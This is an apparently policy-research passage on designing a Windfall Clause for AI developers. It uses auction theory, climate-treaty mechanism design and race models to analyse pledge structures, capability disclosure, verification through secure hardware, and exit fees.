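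*Bidding with Securities* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2005) gives a similar example, based on work by Robert Hansen. Alice and Bob bid for a project that needs an investment of $1 million and would bring in $4 million under Alice or $3 million under Bob. If they bid in cash and the winner pays the loser's bid, Alice wins and pays $2 million. If they bid shares of revenue, Bob offers two thirds, and Alice wins and pays two thirds of her $4 million, or $2.67 million. The winner's profit comes from the gap between the bidders, which bidding in shares narrows. John Riley found that adding a royalty to cash bids raises the seller's revenue for the same reason.

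DeMarzo and colleagues rank forms of payment by steepness, roughly how fast the payment rises with the project's success. Debt is the flattest of the securities they compare, and a call option, under which the seller takes everything above a set amount, is the steepest. Steeper payments bring the seller more revenue. *Endogenous Entry to Security-Bid Auctions*, a 2016 article in the *American Economic Review*, finds that they also attract more bidders when taking part is costly. A Windfall Clause is steep because a firm owes almost nothing until its profits are enormous.

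All this depends on what a firm gets if it refuses. Both firms get zero in the licence example, but in the race a strong firm gets much more than a weak one. Suppose the strong firm could expect 30 without the licence, while the weak firm could not. The strong firm would accept the cash price of 10, which leaves it with 40, but reject the half share, which leaves it with 20. The steeper payment now drives away the firm the organiser most wants (own calculation).

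Che and Kim, in a comment on *Bidding with Securities*, prove a general version of this reversal. They assume that better projects need larger investments, which can include giving up better alternatives. For example, a strong bidder might make a profit of 30 on an investment of 60, and a weak bidder a profit of 10 on an investment of 10. In a cash auction, the strong bidder wins and pays 10. If they bid shares of revenue, the strong bidder can offer only a third, while the weak bidder can offer half. The weak bidder wins and pays a third of its revenue of 20, or 6.7. With call options, the weak bidder wins again and the seller gets nothing (own calculation from Che and Kim's formulas).

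Which of the two results applies to AI depends on whether anyone controls something that firms need. A government that could withhold a licence, or a supplier that could withhold chips, would be in the position of DeMarzo and colleagues' seller. A charity asking for voluntary pledges is in the position Che and Kim describe.

The auction research also gives the organiser a reason to set the form of the pledge. DeMarzo and colleagues find that when bidders may offer any kind of payment and the seller picks the best offer afterwards, bidders choose the form that varies least with profit, because it is the cheapest way for a strong bidder to show its strength. The seller then earns less than under any other arrangement they compare. If AI firms wrote their own pledges, the strong ones would probably offer fixed donations.

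### A choice between a fee and a share

The organiser could instead let each firm choose between a fee and a share. In the licence example, a firm might pay either a fee just under 30 now or half of any later windfall. The strong firm slightly prefers the fee. The weak firm would lose about 20 by paying the fee, so it chooses the share and breaks even. The organiser expects to collect about 40 in total, the same as if both firms gave a share (own calculation).

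The menu has two advantages over requiring every firm to share its profits. The organiser collects the strong firm's fee upfront, before the firm has any profits to hide, and the firm keeps everything it later earns, so it has full reason to invest. But a fee already paid does not make winning less attractive. The firm most likely to win would pay to avoid the profit share, the only term that reduces the incentive to race. Its choice would also reveal to rivals that it was strong.

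Governments that lease out oil fields commonly charge royalties, and many also take an upfront payment. This suits them because they want revenue and can deny firms access to the oil. The organiser of a Windfall Clause wants to change how firms behave, and has no comparable resource to withhold.

A menu could sort firms without removing the incentive to slow down if it let them choose between a lighter pledge and a heavier one that compensates them for losing. Suppose the strong firm has a 0.6 chance of winning a windfall of 100 and the weak firm a 0.2 chance. Each may pledge a further 10 percent of the windfall in return for a payment of 5 if the other wins. The strong firm would pay 6 on average for compensation worth 1, so it declines. The weak firm would pay 2 for compensation worth 3, so it accepts (own calculation). The strong firm gets the lighter pledge it insists on, and the weak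 firm prefers the heavier one. The weak firm also has less to gain by taking risks to overtake, because it would keep less if it won and be compensated if it lost. The compensation would have to come from the strong firm's basic pledge, leaving less for good causes.

### Checking a firm's report against other evidence

Because AI firms use similar chips and methods, a strong firm may have more reason than a weak one to expect a strong rival. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that an organiser can use such differences in belief to make honest reporting each firm's best choice, at little or no cost, by offering each a suitable bet on what the other will report.

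Suppose a strong firm thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival is strong, and a weak firm thinks there is a 30% chance. Strong firms need an extra 20 to sign, but if the organiser offered 20 to any firm claiming to be strong, weak firms would make the same claim. So the organiser attaches a bet to the claim. The firm receives another 15 if its rival also reports being strong, and pays 35 if its rival reports being weak. A strong firm breaks even on the bet on average, while a weak firm loses 20, which cancels its gain from lying (own calculation).

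With more than two types, the method needs convex independence, which means that no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. If one type's beliefs were such an average, a bet that was fair for that type could not lose money on average for every other type. Capability varies continuously, so an extension to infinitely many types is more relevant here. According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), Preston McAfee and Philip Reny proved that under a similar condition a finite menu of contracts can leave every participant with as little surplus as the designer likes.

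Economists have long treated this result as a puzzle, since it suggests that private information is often worth nothing to the people who have it. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) lists several reasons why the method may fail, including risk aversion, limited liability, tight budgets and collusion. All four seem likely among AI firms. For example, two firms that agreed in advance to report strength would both collect on the bet. The stakes required also grow quickly as the firms' beliefs get closer together. If the strong firm puts the chance of a strong rival at 55% and the weak firm puts it at 45%, the bet has to pay 90 and cost 110 to deter the same lie (own calculation).

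Letting firms withdraw after they report does even more damage. In the first bet, the extra 20 only makes up for what a strong firm loses by signing, so if its rival reports weakness, the firm ends up 35 worse off than if it had never signed. If it can still leave, it will, and the bet no longer deters anyone. In *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, Compte and Jehiel study bargaining between parties who privately know their outside options and can always choose to take them. They show that if nobody can subsidise the parties afterwards, some inefficiency is inevitable, however the outside options are correlated. An organiser who wants to use such bets must therefore bind the firms before they report.

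The organiser could also bet with each firm on the firm's own results. In a two-stage mechanism, which does not require correlation between firms, each firm first reports its chance of a windfall, and the organiser settles the payments after seeing the result. A firm that claims a 0.6 chance might receive 20 if it gets a windfall and pay 30 if it does not. A firm telling the truth would break even on average, while one whose real chance is 0.2 would lose 20 on average (own calculation).

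In an AI race, the bet works against the clause's purpose of making winning matter less, because it makes winning worth 50 more relative to not winning. Firms that fail to get a windfall would also have to pay 30 and may have no money, so they would have to deposit it at the start. After a disaster, there might be nobody left to settle the bet with.

### Who receives the money

A firm's donation enmity depends on where the money goes, although this report has so far treated it as fixed. In the two-firm vote, every firm signed once donation enmity fell to 0.125. Suppose a firm could direct part of its donation to causes it values as highly as its own profits, and valued the rest at 70 cents on the dollar. It would have to direct about 58% of the donation to lower its enmity to 0.125 (own calculation).

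Letting the winner choose the causes would leave firms a reason to race, because the winner will value those causes more than the loser does. Bova and colleagues assume that both value them equally. If donation enmity is 0.1 for the winner and 0.4 for the loser, then even under a full pledge a firm values its own safe win at 0.9 and a rival's at 0.6. With public capabilities, disaster risk would be 15.7%, compared with zero if both firms valued the causes at the average of 0.75 (own calculation).

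It is better to agree on the recipients in advance and look for causes that all the firms value about equally. O'Keefe and colleagues list four criteria for distributing the money: support from AI labs, effectiveness, political legitimacy and protection from improper influence. These criteria conflict, because giving the labs more say over the money makes them more willing to sign but makes the public less likely to regard the fund as its own. A fund for research on diseases that worry everybody might satisfy both the labs and the public better than one that pays out through governments or the firms' own foundations.

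### Paying firms when the agreement fails

Even with the all-or-nothing rule, every firm may refuse because it expects the others to. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, removes this difficulty with a contract that an organiser offers to every member of a group. If too few accept, the organiser pays F to each member who did. If enough accept, each of them pays a price S and the organiser provides the good.

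When the contract requires everyone to accept and each person values the good at more than S, accepting is best whatever the others do. In an example from a 2017 Cato Unbound article, a good is worth $100 to each donor and costs each donor $80. A donor gains $20 if the others also donate and collects the bonus if they do not. The same article mentions an experiment by Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, which found that such contracts increase the supply of public goods.

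Even a tiny bonus rules out the equilibrium in which every firm refuses the clause, and a larger one also draws in stronger firms. The table applies the bonus to the two-firm vote on a full pledge, with donation enmity at 0.3 and a safe win worth 1 (own calculation).

| Bonus if the rival refuses | Firms that sign | Disaster risk | Organiser's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 42% | 14.6% | 0 |
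| 0.05 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.025 |
| 0.14 | 60% | 10.0% | 0.066 |
| 0.40 | 75% | 6.3% | 0.15 |

For a 1% chance of a $1 trillion windfall, the bonus of 0.14 would be about $1.4 billion. The early gains in participation cost fairly little, but the bonus cannot bring in the very strongest firms. If almost every firm signs, a firm almost never collects the bonus, so the bonus would have to grow without limit. The organiser's expected cost approaches 0.35, the same as paying each of the two firms a flat 0.175 to join.

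Tabarrok acknowledges that if people's valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum, an organiser who wants to maximise profit from a large group will require about half to accept, and the contract will succeed only about half the time. The LessWrong essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* similarly questions whether these contracts can raise much money, because organisers can seldom identify enough people who value the good above some minimum. The bonus is also designed for people who refuse because they expect others to refuse, so it doesn't address the reason of firms that refuse because they expect to win.

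### When only some firms sign

Tabarrok's contract can also take effect when only some members of a group sign. A Windfall Clause with this term would prevent a single firm from blocking the rest, but its effect would depend heavily on which firms joined. When capabilities are public, only the two most capable firms affect safety, so a coalition of the others has no effect on it.

In this example, the leader is again 0.25 ahead, and each firm decides separately whether to make a full pledge. The table shows the outcomes when donation enmity is 0.3 (own calculation).

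| Who pledges | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Leader only | 83% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Runner-up only | 88% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Both | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A pledge by one firm helps because safety depends on how tempted the runner-up is to overtake the leader. The runner-up has less to lose by coming second if the leader pledges, and less to gain by winning if it pledges itself. A clause that only lagging firms sign can therefore still be useful, even if it never raises any money. This result is more hopeful than Gan's finding that rivals respond weakly when one lab slows down, or Polborn's that the most reckless player sets the level of danger, but it deserves little weight until someone has checked it in a richer model.

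In this example, it would be a mistake to add a fallback to the all-or-nothing rule so that the other firms' pledges still bind if one firm refuses. Without the fallback, the leader would join, because it prefers the 0.70 it gets by joining to the 0.50 it gets if the agreement is cancelled. With the fallback, it refuses and gets 0.88, because the runner-up pledges whatever the leader does. Even the pledge that depends on the lead would give the leader only 0.82. An organiser who promises in advance to keep the remaining pledges can no longer threaten to cancel the agreement.

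### The closest complete design

Climate negotiators face most of these difficulties at once. Countries can refuse to join, they know their own costs of cutting emissions better than others do, and they benefit from cuts made elsewhere. In *Solving the Global Warming Problem*, Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2012) design an agreement that deals with all three.

In the model, a country that makes an effort a to cut pollution bears a cost of a²/(2θ), where θ is its efficiency. Only the country knows θ. A fraction α of the benefit stays at home and the rest goes to the whole world. Without an agreement, the country considers only the benefit at home and chooses an effort of αθ. An effort of θ would be best for the world as a whole.

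A carbon market with equal quotas would give countries the right incentives once they had joined. But the least efficient countries would have to buy so many permits that they might prefer to stay out. Giving them easier quotas would not work, because other countries would then claim to be inefficient.

Martimort and Sand-Zantman replace the market with a menu of two options. A country can pay a fixed sum into a common fund and pollute as before, or pay a larger sum and receive a subsidy for each unit of effort. Inefficient countries take the first option and efficient ones the second. If any country refuses both, the agreement collapses, as under the all-or-nothing rule. The fixed sum equals what the least efficient countries gain from the others' extra effort, so they are just willing to join.

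A higher subsidy gets the countries that take it to make more effort, but it requires larger contributions, which makes joining less attractive. When the market would fail to attract everyone, the best subsidy is always lower than the full benefit of a country's effort to the rest of the world.

Suppose efficiency is spread evenly between 1 and 5, and 60% of the benefit stays at home. The full benefit to others is then 0.4 per unit of effort. The best menu offers a subsidy of 0.3 and charges about 0.28 for the first option and 0.84 for the second. About 38% of countries choose the first. Every country takes part, and the agreement achieves 73% of the possible gain over no agreement (own calculation from the published equations).

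The same strategy would suit a Windfall Clause. The organiser would aim for light terms that the most reluctant firms would just accept and stronger terms for the rest, and would settle for less than complete safety. But strong AI firms are reluctant because they do well without an agreement, not because it is too demanding, as it is for inefficient countries. Efficient countries also reveal themselves to get the subsidy, while weak AI firms have no comparable reason to take on a heavier pledge unless the organiser offers them something in return, such as compensation for losing.

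The model also has so many countries that no single country's private information matters to the others, and everyone can see each country's efforts because satellites can monitor pollution. With only a handful of AI firms, each firm's private information matters a great deal, and satellites can't detect whether a lab has skipped a safety test. A later article, *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate-Change Agreements* (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2016), finds that a simple menu comes close to the best possible agreement, but that weak enforcement and commitment make countries more likely to carry on as before.

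Voluntary agreement can be very expensive even without private information. In *Should We Stop the COPs?*, Bourlès, Laurent-Lucchetti and Rochet (2026) estimate that the largest cut in carbon emissions that 69 countries would all accept is about 35%. This would involve a carbon price of $250 a ton and require richer, cleaner countries to pay the others around $2.5 trillion a year. If countries with dirtier production reduced their emissions per unit of output by 10%, the achievable cut would rise to about 45%.

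Reducing the time that safety takes would make the strongest AI firms less willing to accept a full pledge. If new techniques halved that time in the two-firm example, disaster risk without any clause would fall from 22.9% to 12.0%. The strongest firms would then have even less to fear from the race, and would accept a full pledge only if their donation enmity were at most 0.06, half the previous limit (own calculation).

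## Disclosing and verifying capability before signing

If a pledge depends on the size of the lead, someone has to establish that lead, and most of the evidence is inside the firms. The firms could volunteer this evidence before anyone signs. According to a classic argument in economics, they would, because others could infer from a firm's silence what it was hiding.

### Why silence can give a firm away

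Suppose capabilities range evenly from 0 to 2, every firm can prove its own at no cost, and investors pay more for stronger firms. A firm may stay silent but cannot lie. If nobody disclosed, investors would assume every firm had the average capability of 1, so every firm above 1 would gain by showing its evidence. Investors would then conclude that the silent firms were below 1, with an average of 0.5. Firms between 0.5 and 1 would then disclose, and so on, until only the very weakest had no reason to. Economists call this *unravelling*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

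If disclosure worked for AI firms, their capabilities would be public before the vote, and an organiser could fit the pledge to the gap between firms. But it depends on several assumptions that are all doubtful here.

The argument requires that disclosure do firms little harm. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that otherwise some firms stay silent and investors cannot assume the worst about them. If a firm loses 0.3 by proving its capability, measured in the same units as capability, then firms below 0.6 stay silent, which is 30% of them (own calculation). For an AI firm, the main harm is probably that rivals learn from the disclosure. *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (2024) cites Verrecchia for the point that disclosure can erode a firm's competitive edge in this way. The firm furthest ahead is likely to lose the most, so the argument may fail at its first step, where the strongest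 firm is supposed to disclose.

Investors must also know that the firm has evidence. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a silent firm may have none. If a quarter of firms have no proof of their capability, a third of those that do have it, the ones below 0.67, can stay silent and pass for firms without it (own calculation). An AI firm could plausibly say that its evidence was inconclusive, since METR's estimates of Anthropic's research speed varied widely with the method.

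DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, mention both exceptions and add that disclosure can fail even without them. One reason is that the audience may use what it learns against the firm. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where the other side, if it knew a party's type, would set terms that left that party no better off than refusing. The informed party would therefore rather not reveal its type, and in some equilibria it ends up worse off than if it had no way to disclose anything. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) identifies conditions under which selectively withholding information serves the informed party as well as the best disclosure policy it could have committed to in advance.

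### Who would exaggerate and who would hide

Unravelling also requires that every firm wants to look strong, but under a Windfall Clause, how strong a firm wants to look depends on its audience.

| Audience | What the firm could gain | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and recruits | A higher share price and easier hiring | Overstate |
| A rival some way behind | The rival gives up on overtaking | Overstate |
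| A rival ahead | The leader keeps its precautions | Understate |
| An organiser that pays strong firms to join | A larger payment | Overstate |
| A government that bases a licence fee on capability | A lower fee | Understate |
| The verifier of a pledge that depends on the lead | A smaller pledge if the firm leads, or a larger pledge by its rival if it trails | Overstate |

Whether a firm is likely to exaggerate or conceal its capability matters because tests catch exaggeration much more easily. If a model solves a hard problem in front of an examiner, the firm can do at least that much, but if the model fails, the firm may have held back a better one or not tried very hard. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) assumes the same asymmetry in its model, where a firm can prove that it has made a breakthrough but cannot credibly prove that it has not.

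An advantage of a pledge that depends on a firm's lead over its rival is that both firms gain by exaggerating their own capability, which a test can expose. The leader would also like its rival to look weaker than it is, but the rival has every reason to provide evidence to the contrary. A capability-based licence fee would encourage firms to hide their best models, which an examiner would find much harder to detect.

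### Does openness make the race safer?

Disclosing capability before signing is risky because the firms cannot take the information back if the talks fail. In the two-firm example, disaster risk without a clause is 18.8% if each firm knows only its own capability and 22.9% if each also knows the other's. If successful talks remove the risk entirely, and are equally likely whatever the gap in capability between the firms, disclosure lowers the overall risk only if the talks succeed at least 18% of the time (own calculation).

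That is not a demanding condition, and openness may not be dangerous in the first place. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information usually makes the race riskier, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, often find the reverse. They keep most of the earlier model and change how the winner emerges. In the original, the firm with the higher score (capability minus safety) always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, firm 1 wins with probability

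e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where this e is the base of natural logarithms rather than enmity, and m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the higher score wins for certain and the earlier model returns.

Luck matters most when two firms know they are level. Suppose both have safety s, and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning is worth s times enmity more than losing. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

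s = 2/(m × enmity).

With enmity at 0.5, equally capable firms take full precautions if m is 4 or less and half precautions if m is 8, and their precautions approach zero as m grows (own calculation). So a near-tie, the main source of danger when capabilities are public, is disastrous only if m is so high that a tiny advantage settles the race.

Luck improves safety less in a race between firms that know only their own capability. In such a race, the danger comes from weak firms, and the gap between winner and loser is usually large enough that a little more luck barely changes anyone's chances. As the race becomes less decisive, safety therefore improves faster when capabilities are public, and beyond some point public capabilities are safer than private ones. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, this switch happens at m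 = 6.

Even without luck, openness is more dangerous only if capabilities vary enough. With enmity at 0.5, the top of the capability range has to exceed about 1.67 (own calculation from the race model's formulas). In the two-firm example, the top of the range is 2. The condition printed in the paper gives a threshold of 2.42, apparently because it has a cube where the formulas imply a square.

It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. At m = 6, if one of two equally capable firms drops half its precautions and the other keeps them all, the less careful firm wins 95% of the time (own calculation). In Gan's model of three labs, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If dropping every precaution gained a firm one year, m would be about 0.9, and two equally capable firms would take full precautions whatever their enmity (own calculation), so a Windfall Clause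 would have little danger to remove. But Gan fitted the 2.5 figure rather than measuring it, so it is weak evidence. Openness helps a clause most in moderately decisive races, where firms cut corners but a near-tie is not yet a catastrophe.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. In one, secrecy made a race worse. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. By the time it learned in 1961 that this was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In another case, openness set off the space race, because the public launch of Sputnik showed two close competitors where they stood. These cases can't test the theory, since there is only one for each combination of secrecy and distance between competitors.

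Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, the overall risk rises, because each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. In a summary for general readers, they caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

### How rivals respond to news of progress

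In these models each firm chooses its precautions once. When firms can watch one another and adjust, openness also lets them catch any firm that breaks an agreement to go slowly.

Fudenberg and Koh model this with two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Both firms can keep to the pace of safety research if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it sees a breach. This fails when the rate of disaster during a race is below (1 − g)(α − β), because racing from the start is then more profitable than restraint.

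Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival sees a new model only when the firm deploys it, after a lag L. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unnoticed for the whole lag and build a lead of L(1 − g) that its rival can never close. If the rate of disaster is at least (1 − g)α, the agreement holds however long the lag is. If the rate is between the two thresholds, the agreement holds only if the lag is short enough.

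One of the paper's figures uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. With these values, and a constant rate of disaster whenever the firms are ahead of safety research, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The longest lag that permits restraint is 0.09 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.6 and 0.61 at a rate of 0.9, about seven times as long (own calculation). Seeing internal models early is therefore most valuable when the danger is real but moderate.

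Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that one way to do this is to have an evaluator such as METR work inside the firm. But racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag before progress is revealed, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Their model also assumes that firms start level and know it, so it doesn't settle whether a firm that was secretly ahead would agree to let the evaluator in.

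A firm with private information about its capabilities might fear that disclosing it would spur on its rivals. There is at least anecdotal support for this in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026), which cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In Ding's model, a lab that finds proof of a dangerous capability can publish a warning, which helps outsiders protect themselves, for example by patching software. The warning contains nothing about the lab's general progress, but advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a rival that reads it may speed up. Advanced labs lose more when a rival speeds up, so they withhold more of their findings.

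In Ding's numerical example, 70% of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced. The advanced labs publish 18% of their findings and the others publish 28%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. A larger reward for reporting raises the publication rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning. An accident is slightly less likely with the smaller reward than if nobody could publish warnings, but more likely with the larger one. Ding chose these numbers for illustration, and the changes in risk are less than a tenth of a percentage point. Still, an organiser who paid AI firms to publish test results before signing could cause the same problem. In the model, if there is no outside reward and a lab publishes only to make a shared accident less likely, its warnings always lower the risk, because it would not otherwise accept the competitive disadvantage.

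News of a firm's progress can also discourage its rival, depending on how far the rival has got. In Kocourek's patent race, a firm needs two breakthroughs to win and chooses its effort at every moment. Suppose the patent is worth 1, effort x costs x²/2 per unit of time, and the discount rate is 0.1. When both firms can see each other's progress, a firm with no breakthrough puts in 29% less effort if its rival has one than if its rival has none. A firm with one breakthrough puts in 48% more effort if its rival also has one than if its rival has none (own calculation from Kocourek's equations).

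Kocourek finds that when progress is private but firms can choose to prove it, a firm announces its breakthrough immediately only if research is slow and difficult, because its rival probably has nothing yet. When research is easy, neither firm announces. At intermediate difficulty, each firm would like the other to go first. Once one firm has announced, the other keeps its own progress secret for good. Kocourek and Eugen Kováč have since revised the paper. According to Ding, the 2026 version also shows when revealing progress deters a rival from continuing.

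AI research in 2026 looks more like the easy case, since several firms are making frequent advances with similar methods. If so, the closest competitors, whose relative position matters most for safety, would rarely make voluntary announcements. Firms in Kocourek's model do better when announcing is voluntary than when it is compulsory or impossible, so AI firms would probably resist a rule that forced them to publish.

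Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very strong rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing intermediate breakthroughs. A Windfall Clause shrinks the reward, so firms might disclose more once it binds them, but the organiser needs the information before they sign.

### Checking capability without publishing it

An independent tester could examine both firms in private and announce only what the contract requires. If the pledge depends on the lead, the tester would announce a single number, the gap between the two firms. Ding's model suggests that confidentiality helps substantially. When labs in the model can also report to defenders through a channel that rivals cannot see, the share of public warnings that lead a rival to speed up falls from 61% to 8%. The reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large, even though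 the confidential reports reach fewer defenders.

The tester could be a government institute or a private auditor. A government can keep secrets and compel cooperation, but it may tax or regulate the firm, so the firm could expect the government to use the results to set harsher terms. A private auditor poses less of a threat, but depends on the firm for access and perhaps for its fee. Either would need to test the firm's best internal model with the firm's best tools, or the result would only be a lower limit on the firm's capabilities.

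Testing everything would be expensive, and may be unnecessary. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly verification, a lender inspects a borrower's books only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay in full. An organiser could check only those claims that would reduce a pledge. A leader that is 0.25 ahead gains 0.18 if everyone believes that it is 0.5 ahead. If it would lose that gain and pay a fine of 0.5 when an audit caught it, auditing 26% of such claims is enough to deter the lie. With no fine, the organiser would have to audit every one (own calculation, with donation enmity at 0.3). The organiser must also be able to collect the fine before the race ends, which suggests taking a deposit.

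Another approach is to let a machine make the comparison. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers an inventor who has to show an investor an idea to sell it, but who fears that the investor will then take it without paying. Without protection, the inventor shows nothing. The paper proposes using a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read what happens inside. There, the inventor's AI agent reveals the idea to the investor's AI agent, and the two bargain. The program releases the idea and the payment together if they agree, and deletes everything if they do not.

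Two AI firms could use the same set-up to compare test results. The program would calculate the gap and the pledge that goes with it, and release them only if both firms signed. If talks failed, neither firm would have learned how close the other was, and the gamble of disclosing first would mostly disappear. (A firm might still infer something from the refusal.)

However, the hardware can protect only secrets up to a certain value. Stephenson and colleagues calculate this limit for a secret split among several hardware providers, so that a thief would need a group of them to collude. If three providers would have to collude, each break-in has a 20% chance of detection, and each provider would lose $1 billion if any break-in were detected, the secret is safe if it is worth up to about $2.9 billion. If ten would have to collude, the limit is about $83 billion (own calculation from their final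 formula). An intermediate line in the paper treats the group as caught only if every break-in is detected, which would reduce the three-provider limit to $24 million. The details of a leading AI model might well be worth more than any of these amounts, though a set of test scores would be worth much less.

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), which studies how AI agents respond to evidence about such protection, notes that its guarantees hold only if the hardware and the program running on it are secure. Someone would still have to inspect what the firm loads, because a sealed chip cannot detect whether it is the firm's best model or last year's.

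DiGiovanni and Clifton work out the most that such technology could achieve. They start with the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors verify its military strength, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The country refuses the inspection because it fears a sneak attack, and war follows. AI firms have a similar problem with evidence like the material Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

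DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure. Each side submits a commitment device, such as a computer program, that reveals its type (its private information) only if the other side has submitted the matching device. If both have, each learns the other's type and carries out the agreed plan. If one has not, the other reveals nothing and follows a punishment strategy. They prove that this can support any feasible outcome that gives each side, whatever its type, at least what it could secure for itself while being punished. The agreement no longer needs to be incentive compatible, because neither side can misreport a type that the other verifies.

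Verifying capability before signing makes side payments workable. They failed in the two-firm vote because any weak firm could claim the compensation meant for a strong one. With a donation enmity of 0.2 and a leader at least 0.5 ahead, the race is worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the runner-up, while a full pledge is worth 0.8 to each. Once both have verified the gap, the runner-up can pay the leader 0.25, which leaves the leader with 1.05 and the runner-up with 0.55, so both do better than in the race. With a donation enmity of 0.3, the two firms would be jointly better off without the pledge whenever the gap is above 0.47, so they would not sign in those races. They would sign in closer races, where nearly all the danger lies, and disaster risk would fall to about 0.1%, compared with 14.6% after the private vote (own calculation).

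These figures assume perfect verification, free side payments and bargaining that never breaks down. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their results as an upper limit, and wrote in 2023 that existing systems lacked the abilities they assume. A human institution could approximate part of the scheme, for example by holding both firms' evidence in escrow and opening it only after both had signed, but it could not make a firm's engineers forget what they had learned if the firm later withdrew.

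### What outsiders can check in late 2026

In practice, outsiders see what the firms agree to show them. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed was unusually in-depth, but it depended on the company's consent. Fudenberg and Koh also cite a May 2026 METR pilot study on the risks of AI agents that companies use internally. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, by arrangement with the developers.

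The law gives some officials access to information about developers' AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does not require an outside audit. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission from August 2026 to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models, if necessary with access to source code. The Commission can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. The Act mainly covers models that firms place on the European market, so the Commission has less power over models that a developer keeps for its own research.

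Both laws address whether a model is dangerous. Neither assigns anyone to rank two firms' unreleased models, and a charity that wants to set the size of a pledge cannot see what officials learn about a firm in confidence. An organiser who wanted a Windfall Clause to depend on one firm's lead over another would therefore need the firms to grant access to their models in the contract itself, including models they had not announced.

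## Enforcement, renegotiation and the pledges firms have made

An organiser gains little from access to a firm's unannounced models if the firm can leave the contract as soon as it learns it is ahead. Bova and colleagues think firms would rarely want to leave.

The comparison assumes that all capabilities become public. The leaders who would leave in that case would mostly race safely anyway, so their departure does little harm. This reassurance does not hold when firms learn their capabilities privately.

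### Learning privately that you lead

In this version of the earlier two-firm example, donation enmity is 0.3 and both firms sign a full pledge before they know anything about capabilities. Each firm then learns something about them and may withdraw without penalty. A withdrawal by either firm cancels the clause for both. The table shows what is left of the agreement (own calculation).

| What each firm knows when it decides whether to stay | Races the clause still covers | Disaster risk |
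|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 100% | 0% |
| Both capabilities | 32% | 1.8% |
| Only its own capability | 17% | 14.6% |

The last row matches the earlier vote on a late clause because a firm that can leave freely is in effect voting again, so the organiser has gained nothing from early signing.

A leading firm stays in the agreement if it can see that a rival is close behind, but a firm that knows only its own strength can't tell whether it is leading or how close its rivals are. The credibility that Bova and colleagues found therefore depends on information about firms' capabilities being public.

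### Making exit expensive

An exit fee, measured as a fraction of the value of a safe win, can keep firms in the agreement. Any firm that withdraws would pay it, whether or not its rival withdraws too (own calculation).

| Exit fee | Firms that stay | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 14.6% |
| 0.05 | 58% | 10.4% |
| 0.10 | 75% | 6.3% |
| 0.175 | 100% | 0% |

The exit fee that keeps every firm in, 0.175, equals the flat payment that would have persuaded every firm to join a late clause. An organiser has to pay that subsidy, but no firm ever pays an exit fee that is large enough. Firms that don't yet know their capabilities would agree to the fee, because on average the clause is worth more to them than the race.

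A fixed cash fee would not work for long, however. If a firm has a 1% chance of a windfall worth $1 trillion, a fee of $1.75 billion is enough to keep it in the clause. Once the firm raises that chance to 50%, the fee would have to be $87.5 billion (own calculation). The fee therefore has to grow with the firm's prospects, which outsiders cannot see. A fee in the firm's own shares would track those prospects better, although a share price reflects only what investors know.

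### Renegotiating a pledge

A firm that can't leave may still ask for easier terms. Bova and colleagues suggest that firms could gain from renegotiating once they know more, but leave the subject for later work. In the example, the firms would gain, mostly at the expense of the good causes.

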